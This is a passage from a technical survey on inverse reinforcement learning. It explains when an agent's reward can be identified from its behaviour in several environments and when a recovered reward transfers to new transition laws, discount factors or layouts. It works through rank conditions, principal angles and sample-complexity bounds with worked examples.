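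They apply this to their model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital k and its productivity. The action is an investment rate a, and the next period's capital is (1 − δ)k + ak, where δ is the depreciation rate. Productivity follows its own random process. With 20 levels of capital, 20 of productivity and 20 investment rates, there are 400 states and 8,000 state-action pairs. The volatility of productivity is 0.02 in one environment and 0.04 in the other.

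If the reward can be any function of state and action, the rank is 552 instead of the required 799, so 248 dimensions of the reward remain undetermined. The 20 productivity levels account for 20 of these, and the unchanging rule for capital accounts for the rest. Still, a reward recovered from the two environments correctly predicts the firm's behaviour in a third environment with volatility 0.6, because none of the undetermined terms affects behaviour there.

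Rolland and colleagues then assume the reward is a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its spending on investment. All three relate to figures that a firm reports or an analyst can work out from its accounts. The true weights are 1, 1 and −1. The rank is now 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and the method recovers the reward exactly.

This second result seems to depend on the grid of capital levels. Suppose the firm receives an extra 1 for each unit of capital it holds now and pays an extra γ for each unit it will hold next period. This is a shaping term, so it can't affect investment. It is also a combination of the second and third features, because next period's capital is (1 − δ)k + ak. If capital followed this rule exactly, then with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, weights of 1, 1.21 and −1.9 would lead to the same investment as the true weights at any volatility,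 and the rank could be at most 802. With only 20 levels, capital can't follow the rule exactly, since some investments would take the firm between two levels or beyond the largest. The weights are identified only through these departures from the rule. An economist working with real accounts would do better to compare firms with different discount factors, for which this term doesn't cancel.

### A known deadline

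One environment can also be enough if the agent has a known number of steps left and its reward function doesn't change over time. At the last step, the agent has no future to consider, so its choices show how the immediate rewards of its actions compare. At earlier steps, it also considers where each action leads. The observer can separate these two influences by comparing the agent's policies at different steps.

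In environment A with λ = 1, the agent picks each action half the time at the last step, which shows that both actions earn the same reward. One step earlier, it picks the action that leads to state 1 71% of the time, which shows that state 1 earns 1 more. Under the shaped rewards 0, −0.9, 1.1 and 2, it would choose "move" in state 0 only 29% of the time at the last step.

Shaping affects behaviour here because the shaping terms cancel everywhere except at the start and end of the path, and the agent controls only the second. An unknown reward for the final state could hide the leftover shaping term, so the observer must know what reward, if any, the agent receives there.

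Kuno Kim, Shivam Garg and colleagues analysed this problem in 2021 for deterministic environments with no final reward. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and any known final reward. They assume the agent could be in any state at its last decision. One can then identify the reward up to a constant if and only if action sequences differ enough in how much discounted time they spend in each state. Formally, the lists of these times must span as many dimensions as there are states.

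In a deterministic environment, any deadline of at least d + 1 steps works if the agent can stay in its starting state for a step and can reach every other state within d steps. On a 10-by-10 grid without noise, an agent that starts in a corner can stay there by walking into the wall and can reach every square within 18 steps, so a deadline of 19 steps is enough. A knight that must always move would still be a problem, because at any given step it can only be on squares of one colour.

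The observer needs more data when the agent has a deadline. The policy differs from step to step, so the observer has to estimate it from many separate episodes rather than one long record.

### Normalisations and simplicity

Economists often have only one environment and no finite horizon they can use. They can still identify a unique reward function by adding a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one action in every state. Cao and colleagues show that a finite horizon and a reward that stays the same over time can replace the normalisation if the agent's actions are varied enough. They present this result as an answer to a concern that the economists Magnac and Thesmar raised in 2002.

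If the reward may change at every step, a deadline no longer helps, because each step has its own unknown value function. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose the simplest of the compatible rewards. One of their methods searches for the reward that changes least often. It works backwards from the deadline and keeps each reward function for as long as that function can explain the policy. They prove that this greedy procedure gives the fewest possible changes.

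The test used a 5-by-5 grid over 50 steps, with a reward that switched five times. Given the exact policy, the method found all five switches in each of ten trials. With estimated policies, it needed 8 million trajectories to do as well. It found an average of 3.5 switches with 1 million trajectories and only 1.1 with 200,000, because a reward with fewer switches was enough to explain the noisier estimates.

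Their other method assumes that the reward at every step is a combination of a few features, without knowing what the features are. It looks for a reward with as few features as possible, using an approximation that a computer can solve efficiently. Shehab and colleagues recovered a reward on an open grid and used it to compute policies for two altered grids. They scored each policy by how well it predicted behaviour that was optimal for the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better:

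| Policy | Some moves blocked | Some squares sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the few-features reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| From a method with randomly drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| From maximum entropy IRL | −1.324 | −1.328 |

On the blocked grid, both rival methods did worse than copying the old policy. But the true reward was a combination of two features, so the test shows only that the assumption helps when it holds, not how often real agents satisfy it.

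### When the assumption is false

A restriction can produce a unique answer even if it is false, but some restrictions can be tested with data from a single environment. In a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, a policy has 300 independent probabilities. A state-only reward has only 99 unknown differences between squares, so most policies don't fit any such reward. A normalisation leaves 300 unknown rewards, which can fit every policy, so only data from another environment can show that it is wrong. In environment A, setting the reward for "stay" to 0 gave rewards of 9 and −9 for moving. In environment B, an agent with those rewards would pick the action that leads towards state 1 with probability 0.84, but the actual agent picks it with probability 0.69.

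A false restriction can also pass the available checks. Suppose the true rewards of the agent in A are 0, −0.9, 1.1 and 2. Its policy is the same as if it received 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0, so the state-only equations have a solution even though the restriction is false. The observer could detect the mistake only in another environment, such as the one where both actions are disabled.

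Even two environments that pass the rank test can mislead an observer in this way. Suppose the observer watches the can-collecting robot with its old battery and with the better one, and assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. The equations are all consistent, and they have one solution up to a constant:

| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| High charge, search | 2 | −0.5 |
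| High charge, wait | 1 | 1 |
| Low charge, search | −0.5 (old battery), 1.5 (new battery) | 2.56 |
| Low charge, wait | 1 | 1.56 |
| Low charge, recharge | 0 | 5.56 |

With the better battery, the robot searches more often on a low charge because it needs rescuing less often. The observer has assumed that the immediate reward for searching is the same with both batteries, so it has to attribute the change to the charge the robot has after a search. A search now more often leaves the robot on a low charge instead of ending in a rescue, which would give it a high charge. The observer concludes that the robot likes being on a low charge, and can fit this with the robot's other choices only by inferring a large reward for docking. If the dock then breaks, the observer will expect the robot to keep trying it, but the robot will usually search or wait for cans instead.

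## When does a recovered reward work in a new environment?

To predict what an agent will do in a particular new environment, an observer may not need to identify its reward up to a constant. For example, if the lights in an office run on a timer, the observer doesn't need to know whether the can-collecting robot gets an extra reward for having them on.

Rolland and colleagues prove a condition for a recovered reward to work in a new environment when the agent is entropy-regularised. Suppose an observer knows the agent's policies in environments 1 and 2. The condition holds exactly when every reward function consistent with both policies produces the optimal policy in environment 3.

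### The condition for transfer

The observer's reward function can differ from the true one only by a term that lies in the shaping spaces of both environment 1 and environment 2. Such a term leaves behaviour in environment 3 unchanged exactly when it also lies in the shaping space of environment 3. The recovered reward is therefore guaranteed to work in environment 3 if and only if every term in both of the first two shaping spaces is also in the third. If a term is in the first two but not the third, adding it to the true reward gives a reward function that fits both known policies but leads to a suboptimal policy in environment 3.

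Rolland and colleagues write the condition in terms of ranks. Let M₁₂ be the stacked matrix from the rank condition for environments 1 and 2, and M₁₂₃ the larger matrix for all three. Transfer is certain if and only if

rank M₁₂ = rank M₁₂₃ − |S|

This is the same condition. The intersection of the first two shaping spaces has dimension 2|S| − rank M₁₂, and the intersection of all three has dimension 3|S| − rank M₁₂₃. The equation holds exactly when these dimensions are equal. Since the second intersection is contained in the first, equal dimensions make them the same space, so environment 3 rules out no further rewards.

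As with the rank condition, the observer can run this test before watching the agent in environment 3. If the environment passes, the observer can already predict the agent's policy there, so watching the agent would reveal nothing new about its reward. If it fails, some of the remaining reward functions give a wrong prediction, and watching the agent would rule them out.

With only one source environment, the condition is much stricter. The source's shaping space must lie inside the new environment's, and since both have |S| dimensions, they must be identical. Environments C and D have identical shaping spaces, but this is rare. Two different environments can't have identical shaping spaces if they have the same discount factor and some action, such as "stay", has the same effect in both. A shaping term's values for that action determine its potential, so each term must come from the same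 potential in both environments. Every potential must then have the same expected next value under each of the other actions, so the transition probabilities must be the same too.

The earlier example with four states shows how additional environments extend the reach of a recovered reward. Only "move" varies there, and it leads from each state to one fixed state, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible versions of it. After seeing the first two environments, the observer can't rule out potentials with one value at states 1 and 2 and another at states 3 and 4. In both environments, "move" leads from state 1 to state 3 or 4, and from every other state to state 1 or 2. Transfer is certain to any version of "move" that fits this description, which leaves two options for each state, or 16 versions in all. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table:

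| Observed environments | Free dimensions | Versions of "move" with certain transfer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 |
| First and third | 2 | 9 |
| First and second | 2 | 16 |
| Second and third | 2 | 27 |
| All three | 1 | 256 |

Every pair of environments leaves two dimensions of the reward free, but the second and third environments together support three times as many predictions as the first and third. The number of free dimensions is therefore a poor guide to how useful a recovered reward will be.

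The third environment isn't among the 16, because "move" leads from state 4 to state 3 there. The two ranks are 6 and 11, and 11 − 4 is 7, so the test fails. With a discount factor of 0.9, an observer who has seen only the first two environments could recover a reward that is 0.9 too high for moving from state 4 in the third.

### Unseen winds

Rolland and colleagues tried out the theorem on a 10-by-10 grid with wind. Each of the 400 states combines the agent's square with one of four wind directions. The agent moves up, down, left or right with some noise, and the wind pushes it one further step. At every step, the simulation draws a new wind direction from a fixed distribution. The environments differ only in this distribution.

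In Rolland and colleagues' experiment, the wind is an exogenous variable, so no number of environments can identify the reward. Each new environment up to the fourth reduced the ambiguity, and later ones made no difference. With four environments, the condition for transfer to other wind distributions also held. They recovered a reward from four environments and used it to compute a policy for a wind distribution that none of the four had. The policy was optimal, even though the recovered reward differed from the true one by more than a constant.

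They conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of directions the wind can take. A short calculation supports this, assuming that the wind recorded in the state is the one that pushes the agent. The environments then differ only in how likely each wind direction is at the next step. Comparing the agent's four moves, as on the grid without wind, shows that a shared shaping term must come from potentials that differ only by a constant between environments. For environments with wind distributions p₁ and p₂, the potential w must also satisfy

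Σ_e [p₂(e) − p₁(e)] w(x, e) = the same number on every square x

where the sum runs over the wind directions e. Each further environment adds a requirement of this form. But the weights p₂(e) − p₁(e) always add up to zero, so with four directions only three such requirements can be independent. The fourth environment supplies the third of them, and a fifth has nothing to add. The number of free dimensions falls from 400 with one environment to 301, 202 and finally 103.

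By the same calculation, an observer who has seen only two of the four environments can predict behaviour under any wind distribution that is a weighted combination of the two observed ones, such as their average, but not under others. The calculation relies on each wind direction being independent of the last. If the next direction depended on the present one, each environment would add a separate requirement for each present direction, and fewer environments might be enough. That may be why two were enough for transfer in the investment model, where productivity is persistent.

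The 103 free dimensions are harmless only if the wind distribution is the only thing that changes. Most of them are shaping terms based on the agent's square, and these could affect behaviour if someone added a wall.

### New discount factors

An observer may also want to predict how the agent would behave if it were more or less patient. Behaviour under two discount factors identifies the reward up to a constant unless some non-constant function of the state has the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes. Rolland and colleagues show that even when such a function exists, a reward recovered from two discount factors can give the optimal policy for every other discount factor. This holds if one action commutes with each of the others, meaning that the order in which the agent takes the two actions doesn't affect the probabilities of where it ends up. For example,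 an action that always leaves the whole state unchanged commutes with every other action.

Suppose action b commutes with every other action. The average of z two steps ahead doesn't depend on the second action, so we can take that action to be b. Taking any action a and then b has the same outcome as taking b and then a, where a is the second action, so the average doesn't depend on a either. Repeating the argument shows that the agent can't influence the average of z at any later step. The only terms left undetermined are built from such functions, so they give the agent no incentive under any discount factor.

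Without a commuting action, the agent may be able to influence z two steps ahead even if it can't influence it one step ahead. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. The choice of action doesn't affect the chance of being in state 3 at the next step, but from state 2, the chance of being in state 3 two steps later is 29% after the first action and 33% after the second.

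We can work out what goes wrong in this example. Let z be 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere, and suppose the observer has seen discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Apart from a constant, the undetermined part of the reward is a multiple of

z now − (γ₁ + γ₂) × (average z one step ahead) + γ₁γ₂ × (average z two steps ahead)

An agent with discount factor γ adds this term up over time. A visit to state 3 that is t ≥ 2 steps ahead enters the total three times, with a combined weight of γ^(t−2)(γ − γ₁)(γ − γ₂). The weight is zero when γ equals γ₁ or γ₂, so neither observed policy reveals the term, but it is nonzero for any other discount factor. If the observed factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the term makes a visit two steps ahead worth −0.04 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 and +0.21 to one with a factor of 0.2. The observer would wrongly expect one of these agents to avoid state 3 and the other to seek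 it, and the sign of the error determines which agent does which.

Commuting is sufficient for transfer but not necessary. On the windy grid, moves don't commute at the edges. An agent at the left edge that tries to go left and then goes right ends up one square further right than if it had gone right and then left. Even so, Rolland and colleagues found that two discount factors were enough for transfer to a third.

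### Transfer to every transition law

An observer who wants a reward that works however the environment changes has to identify it up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for entropy-regularised agents and some related kinds in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They consider all transition laws within some distance, however small, of the observed one, together with all possible limits on safety costs. The rewards that explain the agent's behaviour all give the right policy in every one of these cases if and only if they all differ from the true reward only by a constant. Behaviour in a single environment with more than one state is therefore never enough unless the observer can restrict the possible rewards in advance.

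A small change to the environment can make any leftover shaping term affect behaviour. Suppose the observer can't rule out a term that comes from a non-constant potential w, and that one action in one state changes so that it leads slightly more often to a state where w is higher than its average over the action's possible next states. Given the unchanged actions, the old term could still come only from w, but w now gives a different shaping term for the changed action. The old term is no longer a shaping term, so it affects behaviour. For instance, if waiting made the office lights even slightly more likely to come on, an extra reward for light would give the robot a reason to wait. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that there are two transition laws near the original such that every leftover term affects behaviour under at least one of them.

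In later work, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the result for any full-dimensional set of transition laws, meaning that all the transition probabilities can vary independently, at least a little. The windy grids don't form such a set, because their wind distributions vary in only three numbers, while a general transition law with 400 states and four actions has 638,400 independent numbers. The result also concerns exact transfer, where any loss counts as failure. For approximate transfer, they use the principal angles between shaping spaces to measure how much two environments differ.

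The 2023 paper includes safety limits because they can hide part of the reward. In one of its examples, an agent in a single state chooses between actions with rewards of 0 and 2. At a temperature of 1, it would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a safety rule limits this to 75%. An observer who knows about the rule learns only that the rewards differ by at least log 3, or about 1.1. An observer who doesn't know about it infers a difference of exactly log 3 and expects the agent to choose the better action 75% of the time even without the rule.

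### Feedback from a single layout

Besides giving demonstrations, people can give a learner feedback by saying which of two paths is better, correcting a path, or stopping the learner partway. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback of these kinds in one layout can still leave the reward ambiguous in ways that matter in another layout.

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, feedback gives information about the weights only when two paths differ in their feature totals. Two paths in layout 2 may differ in a way that no combination of differences between paths in layout 1 can reproduce. The weights can then change in some direction without affecting any comparison in layout 1, but a large enough change in that direction reverses the preference between the two paths in layout 2. In one test domain, for example, stepping on lava has a weight of −8. If layout 1 had no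 lava, changing this weight to +8 would not change any of the feedback from layout 1.

In one pair of small gridworlds, rewards transfer in only one direction. This can't happen for an entropy-regularised agent whose reward can be any function of state and action, because one environment's shaping space would have to lie strictly inside the other's, and the two spaces have equal dimension.

Larian and colleagues also tested how well rewards transfer to new layouts. In each of two domains, they held out 10 of the 50 layouts and let their program choose feedback from the other 40, repeating this with 10 random seeds. On the held-out layouts, policies based on the learned rewards did as well as the optimal policies in the first domain and almost as well in the second. Policies based on the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse in both. But the held-out layouts came from the same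 generator as the others, and the program knew the true reward when it chose the feedback, advantages that an observer learning from whatever environments are available doesn't have.

### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

With finite data, the recovered reward also contains estimation error, which carries over to the new environment. Villin and colleagues separate this error from the ambiguity, again for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their algorithm chooses an environment for each round of demonstrations. After n rounds, the loss from using the estimated reward in any of the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n. In other environments, the loss shrinks at the same rate but may approach a value above zero, because some of the reward may not affect behaviour in any available environment.

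Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how estimation error spreads when one source environment has expert demonstrations and one target environment has ordinary records of states and actions. A single source can't determine the reward, so they use an anchor, such as a known reward for giving a patient no treatment.

The obvious method first estimates the reward from the source data, then treats that estimate as correct when solving the target problem. The first stage fits a value function to an equation. The fit is never perfect, and any remaining mismatch becomes an error in the reward that passes directly into the target values. Hao and colleagues instead solve the source and target equations together. They show that this adds a correction to the target equation that cancels this reward error, apart from second-order effects.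 Errors in the estimated transition laws remain. The joint problem is also larger, so they don't claim that their method does better on every finite sample.

They compared the two methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, which are the combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The target differed slightly from the source in its transition probabilities, by 1.5 percentage points on average in total variation distance, and its discount factor was 0.975 instead of 0.95. Each episode lasted 20 steps. There were 25,000 target episodes and between 2,500 and 12,500 source episodes. The table gives averages over 100 runs with 2,500 source episodes. Regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one:

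| Target temperature | Squared error in state values, two stages | Squared error in state values, joint | Regret, two stages | Regret, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

At the lowest temperature, the joint method also reduced the squared error in action values from 5.41 to 3.17, with each action weighted by how often it appears in the target data. Its advantage shrank as the number of source episodes grew.

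The joint method estimated the value of each state far more accurately, but its policies were only slightly better. One likely reason is that an error that raises the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount doesn't change which action looks best. The method would therefore be more useful for predicting how well patients will do under a policy than for finding a policy.

The experiment doesn't test whether the anchor is correct, because Hao and colleagues measured regret and value errors against the reward implied by the source policy and the anchor together. A false anchor would have affected both the estimates and the standard they were compared with. In a real hospital, if the assumed reward for withholding treatment were wrong, both methods could converge on the wrong policy for the target, no matter how many patients the records covered.

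## How different must the environments be when data are limited?

The rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes the observer knows the agent's policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the observer can at best find a reward function under which the observed behaviour is nearly optimal. If two environments only narrowly meet the rank condition, that reward function can still be badly wrong.

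### A reversed reward that almost fits

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in their 2024 paper. There are two states and two actions, the discount factor is 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The agent receives 1 at each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. The table shows the chance that the next state is state 0:

| | First environment | Second environment | Third environment |
|---|---|---|---|
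| State 0, action a | 75% | 25% + β | 100% |
| State 0, action b | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| State 1, either action | 75% | 25% | 0% |

In the first environment, the agent's choices have no effect, so it picks each action half the time. It would do the same with the reversed reward, which is −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the second environment, the choice matters only in state 0, where action a makes the agent slightly more likely to stay.

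The first two environments pass the rank test for every β above 0. But when β is small, the agent's behaviour in both is almost optimal for the reversed reward. With β = 0.01, the agent picks action b on 50.23% of its visits to state 0 in the second environment, and with the reversed reward it would do so on 49.77%. Under the reversed reward, the observed behaviour falls short of the best possible total by only about 0.0001. (All losses in this example include the entropy bonus.) An observer would need about 49,000 visits to state 0 before the difference in frequencies was twice the standard error, and halving β would quadruple that number.

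Suppose the observer settles on the reversed reward and uses it in the third environment, where the agent can stay in state 0 or move to state 1 for good. The true reward leads the agent to move on 79% of its visits to state 0. The reversed reward leads it to stay on 96% of them. That costs 9.6 in total discounted reward if the agent starts in state 0 and nothing if it starts in state 1, or 4.81 on average. (The paper's printed formula for the third environment seems to contain a misprint. The version in the table reproduces the paper's figures.)

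### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with the principal angles between two shaping spaces, which measure how far apart the spaces point. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until no dimensions are left. With n states, this gives n angles in increasing order, none above 90 degrees.

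The first principal angle between two shaping spaces is always zero, because both spaces contain the constant rewards. The second is the smallest angle between the directions that remain once the constants are removed. The pair fails the rank test if this second angle is zero, because the spaces then share non-constant rewards. Otherwise it passes, by a margin that grows with the angle.

A computer can find the angles by building a basis of perpendicular unit vectors for each shaping space and multiplying the transpose of one basis matrix by the other. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the angles.

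In the example with β = 0.01, the second principal angle is only 0.37 degrees, even though the chance of going to state 0 drops from 75% to about 25%. The drop is nearly the same for every state and action, so it changes the expected value of any potential by nearly the same amount everywhere. That adds little more than a constant to each shaping term. Transition laws that differ a lot can therefore have almost the same shaping space.

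The converse can't happen. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the sine of the largest principal angle is at most

γ/(1 − γ) × √(|S|/|A|) × the spectral norm of the difference between the transition matrices

so transition laws that are close enough always have small angles between them. The bound can be very loose. For environments A and B it is 9, which is no help because a sine can't exceed 1. The actual sine is 0.047.

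### From a small angle to a large error

Suppose the observer has found a reward function under which the agent's behaviour in each of two environments falls short of optimal by at most ε. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a policy based on this reward function is nearly optimal for the true reward under every transition law. Its loss is at most

ε / [ηκ sin²(θ/2)]

where θ is the second principal angle, and η and κ are positive constants that depend on the kind of entropy bonus, the temperature and the range of possible rewards.

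The proof defines the distance between two reward functions in an environment as the size of the part of their difference that is perpendicular to the environment's shaping space. If this distance is d, the optimal policy for one reward function loses between κd²/2 and d²/(2η) under the other.

1. The agent's behaviour loses at most ε under the recovered reward, so in each observed environment the recovered reward is within √(2ε/κ) of the true one. Call this distance w.
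2. Now ignore constants and picture each shaping space as a line through the true reward. The recovered reward lies within w of both lines, so it lies where two strips of half-width w cross. Their overlap is a rhombus, and its farthest corner is w/sin(θ/2) from the centre.
3. In any new environment, the loss is at most the square of this distance divided by 2η, which gives the bound.

When the lines are nearly parallel, the rhombus is long and thin, so the observer knows the reward precisely across the rhombus but hardly at all along its length. Halving a small angle between the lines doubles the possible error in the reward and quadruples the bound on the loss.

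The table gives these factors for the example above and for environment A paired with each of two others. In environment B, "move" works only half the time, and in the other, neither action has any effect.

| Pair of environments | Second angle | Factor for reward error, 1/sin(θ/2) | Factor for loss, 1/sin²(θ/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with β = 0.01 | 0.37° | 313 | 98,000 |
| Example with β = 0.1 | 3.8° | 30 | 900 |
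| A and B | 2.7° | 42 | 1,800 |
| A and A with both actions disabled | 42° | 2.8 | 7.8 |

This explains why it took about 2,700 visits to one state in B to distinguish the shaped rewards 0, −0.9, 1.1 and 2 from the true ones. With both actions disabled, about 23 visits are enough.

For more than two environments, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the pair with the largest second angle. They note that the result may be loose. In the earlier four-state example, all three environments together identified the reward, but no pair did. The second angle is zero for every pair, so this approach gives no guarantee.

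### Transfer to similar environments

Behaviour in a single environment is never enough for exact transfer to every nearby transition law. It can be enough if the observer accepts some loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward recovered from one environment loses at most

(2/η) × max{2ε/κ, D² sin²(θ_max)}

in another, where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two and D is the greatest distance between any two reward functions that the observer considers possible. More demonstrations reduce ε but not the second term, which depends on how much the environment has changed.

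The shaped rewards fit behaviour in A perfectly, but the loss from using them elsewhere grows with the angle from A. A policy based on them loses about 0.007 in total in B, which is 2.7 degrees from A, and about 0.92 when both actions are disabled, which is 42 degrees from A. (With two states, the second angle is also the largest.) The small angle between A and B makes B a poor second environment for identifying the reward, but it also means that a reward recovered from A alone works well in B.

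With more states, two environments can be too similar to identify the reward, yet different enough that a reward recovered in one may fail in the other. In the building with three rooms, a broken dock leaves five of the six dimensions of the shaping space unchanged. The second angle is then zero, so the pair doesn't identify the reward. But the largest angle is positive, so a reward recovered with a working dock may still fail with a broken one.

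Villin and colleagues used principal angles to build sets of ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. When all ten had the same shaping space, methods that learned from a single environment did about as well as those that learned from all of them. As the environments became more diverse, the single-environment methods increasingly stopped improving with more data. In sets where every pair of environments was about equally far apart, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.18 after 100 demonstrations from one environment, compared with 0.03 after 100 demonstrations spread evenly over all ten.

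### How large are the constants?

The angle is only part of the bound. For the entropy bonus used so far, known as Shannon entropy, the rest of the bound grows in proportion to

|A|^(2 + H) × exp(2RH/λ)

and some smaller factors. R is the largest possible absolute reward, λ is the temperature, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The bound is therefore exponential in the horizon, and it also grows rapidly as the agent becomes more deterministic.

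The exponential comes from actions that the agent almost never takes. Their frequencies provide little information about their rewards, and the proof has to allow for the rarest action possible. With two actions, γ = 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, it allows for an action that the agent takes about once in a trillion visits, but in environment A the agent takes the less likely action 29% of the time.

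In the example with β = 0.01, again allowing any rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of ε is about 10²³. The angle contributes a factor of about 10⁵ to this. For the reversed reward, the actual loss in the third environment is about 40,000 times the shortfall in the second. Halving the temperature would multiply the bound by about a billion.

The constants are smaller for an agent with a different bonus, called Tsallis entropy. An action's probability then falls roughly as the inverse square of its disadvantage instead of exponentially, so bad actions remain more common. The bound grows with the fifth power of the horizon and, at low temperatures, with about the fourth power of 1/λ. In the two-state example, the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the angle falls from about 10¹⁸ to about 10¹², which is still far too large to be of practical use.

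Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these conditions are sufficient for the worst case, and they leave open how far the constants can be improved. The bound is more useful for showing how the loss depends on the angle than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. It also doesn't apply to a strictly optimal agent, because the proof assumes that behaviour changes with every change in reward outside the shaping space.

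### Fitting one reward to several experts

To find a reward function that nearly fits all the observed behaviour, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add up the agent's shortfalls in the different environments and minimise the sum. They describe the data as coming from several experts with the same reward, one in each environment. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. For the current reward, compute a nearly optimal policy in each environment.
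2. Run these policies and record how much discounted time they spend on each state-action pair.
3. Compare these times with those in the demonstrations. Lower the reward of pairs that the computed policies use more than the experts do, and raise the reward of pairs that they use less.
4. If the new reward lies outside the permitted range, replace it with the nearest one inside.

The procedure outputs the average of the rewards from all rounds. The summed shortfall is convex in the reward, so the procedure can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

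Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about K/ε² demonstrations from each of K experts and K²/ε² rounds are enough to bring every expert's shortfall below ε with high probability. The constants are again large. With two experts, two states and two actions, the proof requires about 16 million demonstrations from each expert to bring the average shortfall per step down to 0.01 with a 5% chance of failure.

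By this count, halving the angle requires 16 times as many demonstrations, because ε must be four times smaller to keep the same guarantee. In the two-state example, however, halving β only quadrupled the number of visits needed to tell the two reward functions apart.

### Two winds

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a 6-by-6 grid. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. With probability β, the wind pushed the agent one square further after its move. The wind in each environment always blew the same way, so its direction wasn't part of the state, unlike in the windy grid of Rolland and colleagues.

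They tried wind strengths β of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and between 1,000 and 1 million 100-step demonstrations from each expert. For every combination, they ran the algorithm for 30,000 rounds on ten different true rewards, each of which gave +1 or −1 to ten random state-action pairs. The temperature was 0.3.

The second principal angle and the accuracy of the recovered reward both increased with the strength of the wind. Accuracy also improved with more demonstrations. When the angle was small, the recovered reward depended heavily on the algorithm's initial reward, as one would expect if the data hardly constrain some directions.

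They then used the recovered rewards in two new environments. One had a south wind of strength 1. The other had no wind, but each action moved the agent in a new direction. For example, "right" moved it down. Transfer improved as the angle increased in both environments, and it improved more with the shifted actions. A likely reason is that a reward that partly encodes the old policy favours particular actions, which now move the agent the wrong way.

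The results fit the theory, though the experiment varied the angle only by varying the wind. The method also needed a great many demonstrations, even on a grid of 36 squares, because with too few it fits random variation in the sample. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest describing the reward with fewer features so that there is less to estimate.

### When the transition law is also an estimate

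The observer may have to estimate the transition laws too. Rolland and colleagues' singular-value test allows for errors in these estimates. Rolland and colleagues also prove that reducing the error in each transition matrix to ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². An earlier general result had implied 1/ε⁴.

Principal angles are less misleading than the rank here because they change only gradually with the transition probabilities. Environments C and D have identical shaping spaces, but they seemed to pass the rank test when the observer overestimated how often "stay" works in D by one percentage point. The same error raises the second principal angle only from 0 to 0.35 degrees, so the observer can see that the pair is barely informative at best.

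The observer still can't tell from this angle alone whether the environments truly differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the error in the sine of each angle is at most γ/(1 − γ) × √(|S|/|A|) times the summed errors in the two transition laws. For A and B, the summed errors must be below about 0.005 for this bound to confirm that the second angle is above zero.

Cao and colleagues noted in 2021 that their equations for the two value functions must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data don't become large errors in the solution. They proposed checking the ratio of the largest singular value to the second-smallest. This ratio is about 51 for A paired with B, and about 20 for A paired with the environment where both actions are disabled. The angles for the same two pairs differ far more, at 2.7 and 42 degrees.

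The two measures differ because the ratio concerns errors in the value functions, while the angle concerns errors in the reward. With both actions disabled and γ = 0.9, an error of 10 in a state's value changes the inferred reward there by only 1. The angle therefore seems the better measure for an observer who wants to infer the reward.

### Faster rates

In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that fewer demonstrations are needed than their earlier analysis suggested. They studied the same kind of estimator, with one expert in one environment, a fixed number of steps and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Earlier proofs had bounded the expert's shortfall under the recovered reward by a multiple of 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The new bound is proportional to 1/n, so halving the bound takes twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many.

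The sampling error in the expert's average features and the resulting error in the weights are both on the order of 1/√n. If the weights are exactly right, the expert's shortfall is zero, which is its minimum. Near a minimum, a smooth function grows with the square of the distance, so the shortfall is on the order of 1/n. The earlier proof bounded the shortfall by the sampling error. Most of the new proof shows that the curvature of the loss function doesn't change too quickly near the true weights.

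The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, if the error in each direction is weighted by the curvature in that direction. The curvature measures how strongly the agent's behaviour responds to a change in the reward in that direction. Where the response is weak, the reward can remain very uncertain even though the weighted error is small. In the two-state example, the curvature in the direction that separates the true reward from its reverse is proportional to β², which is why halving β quadruples the number of visits needed.

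For deterministic transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With d features and temperature λ, for any estimator there is a true reward for which the weighted squared error is at least of order λd/n with probability at least one half. With random transitions, the upper bound can be larger, and it is unknown whether any computationally efficient method would close the gap.

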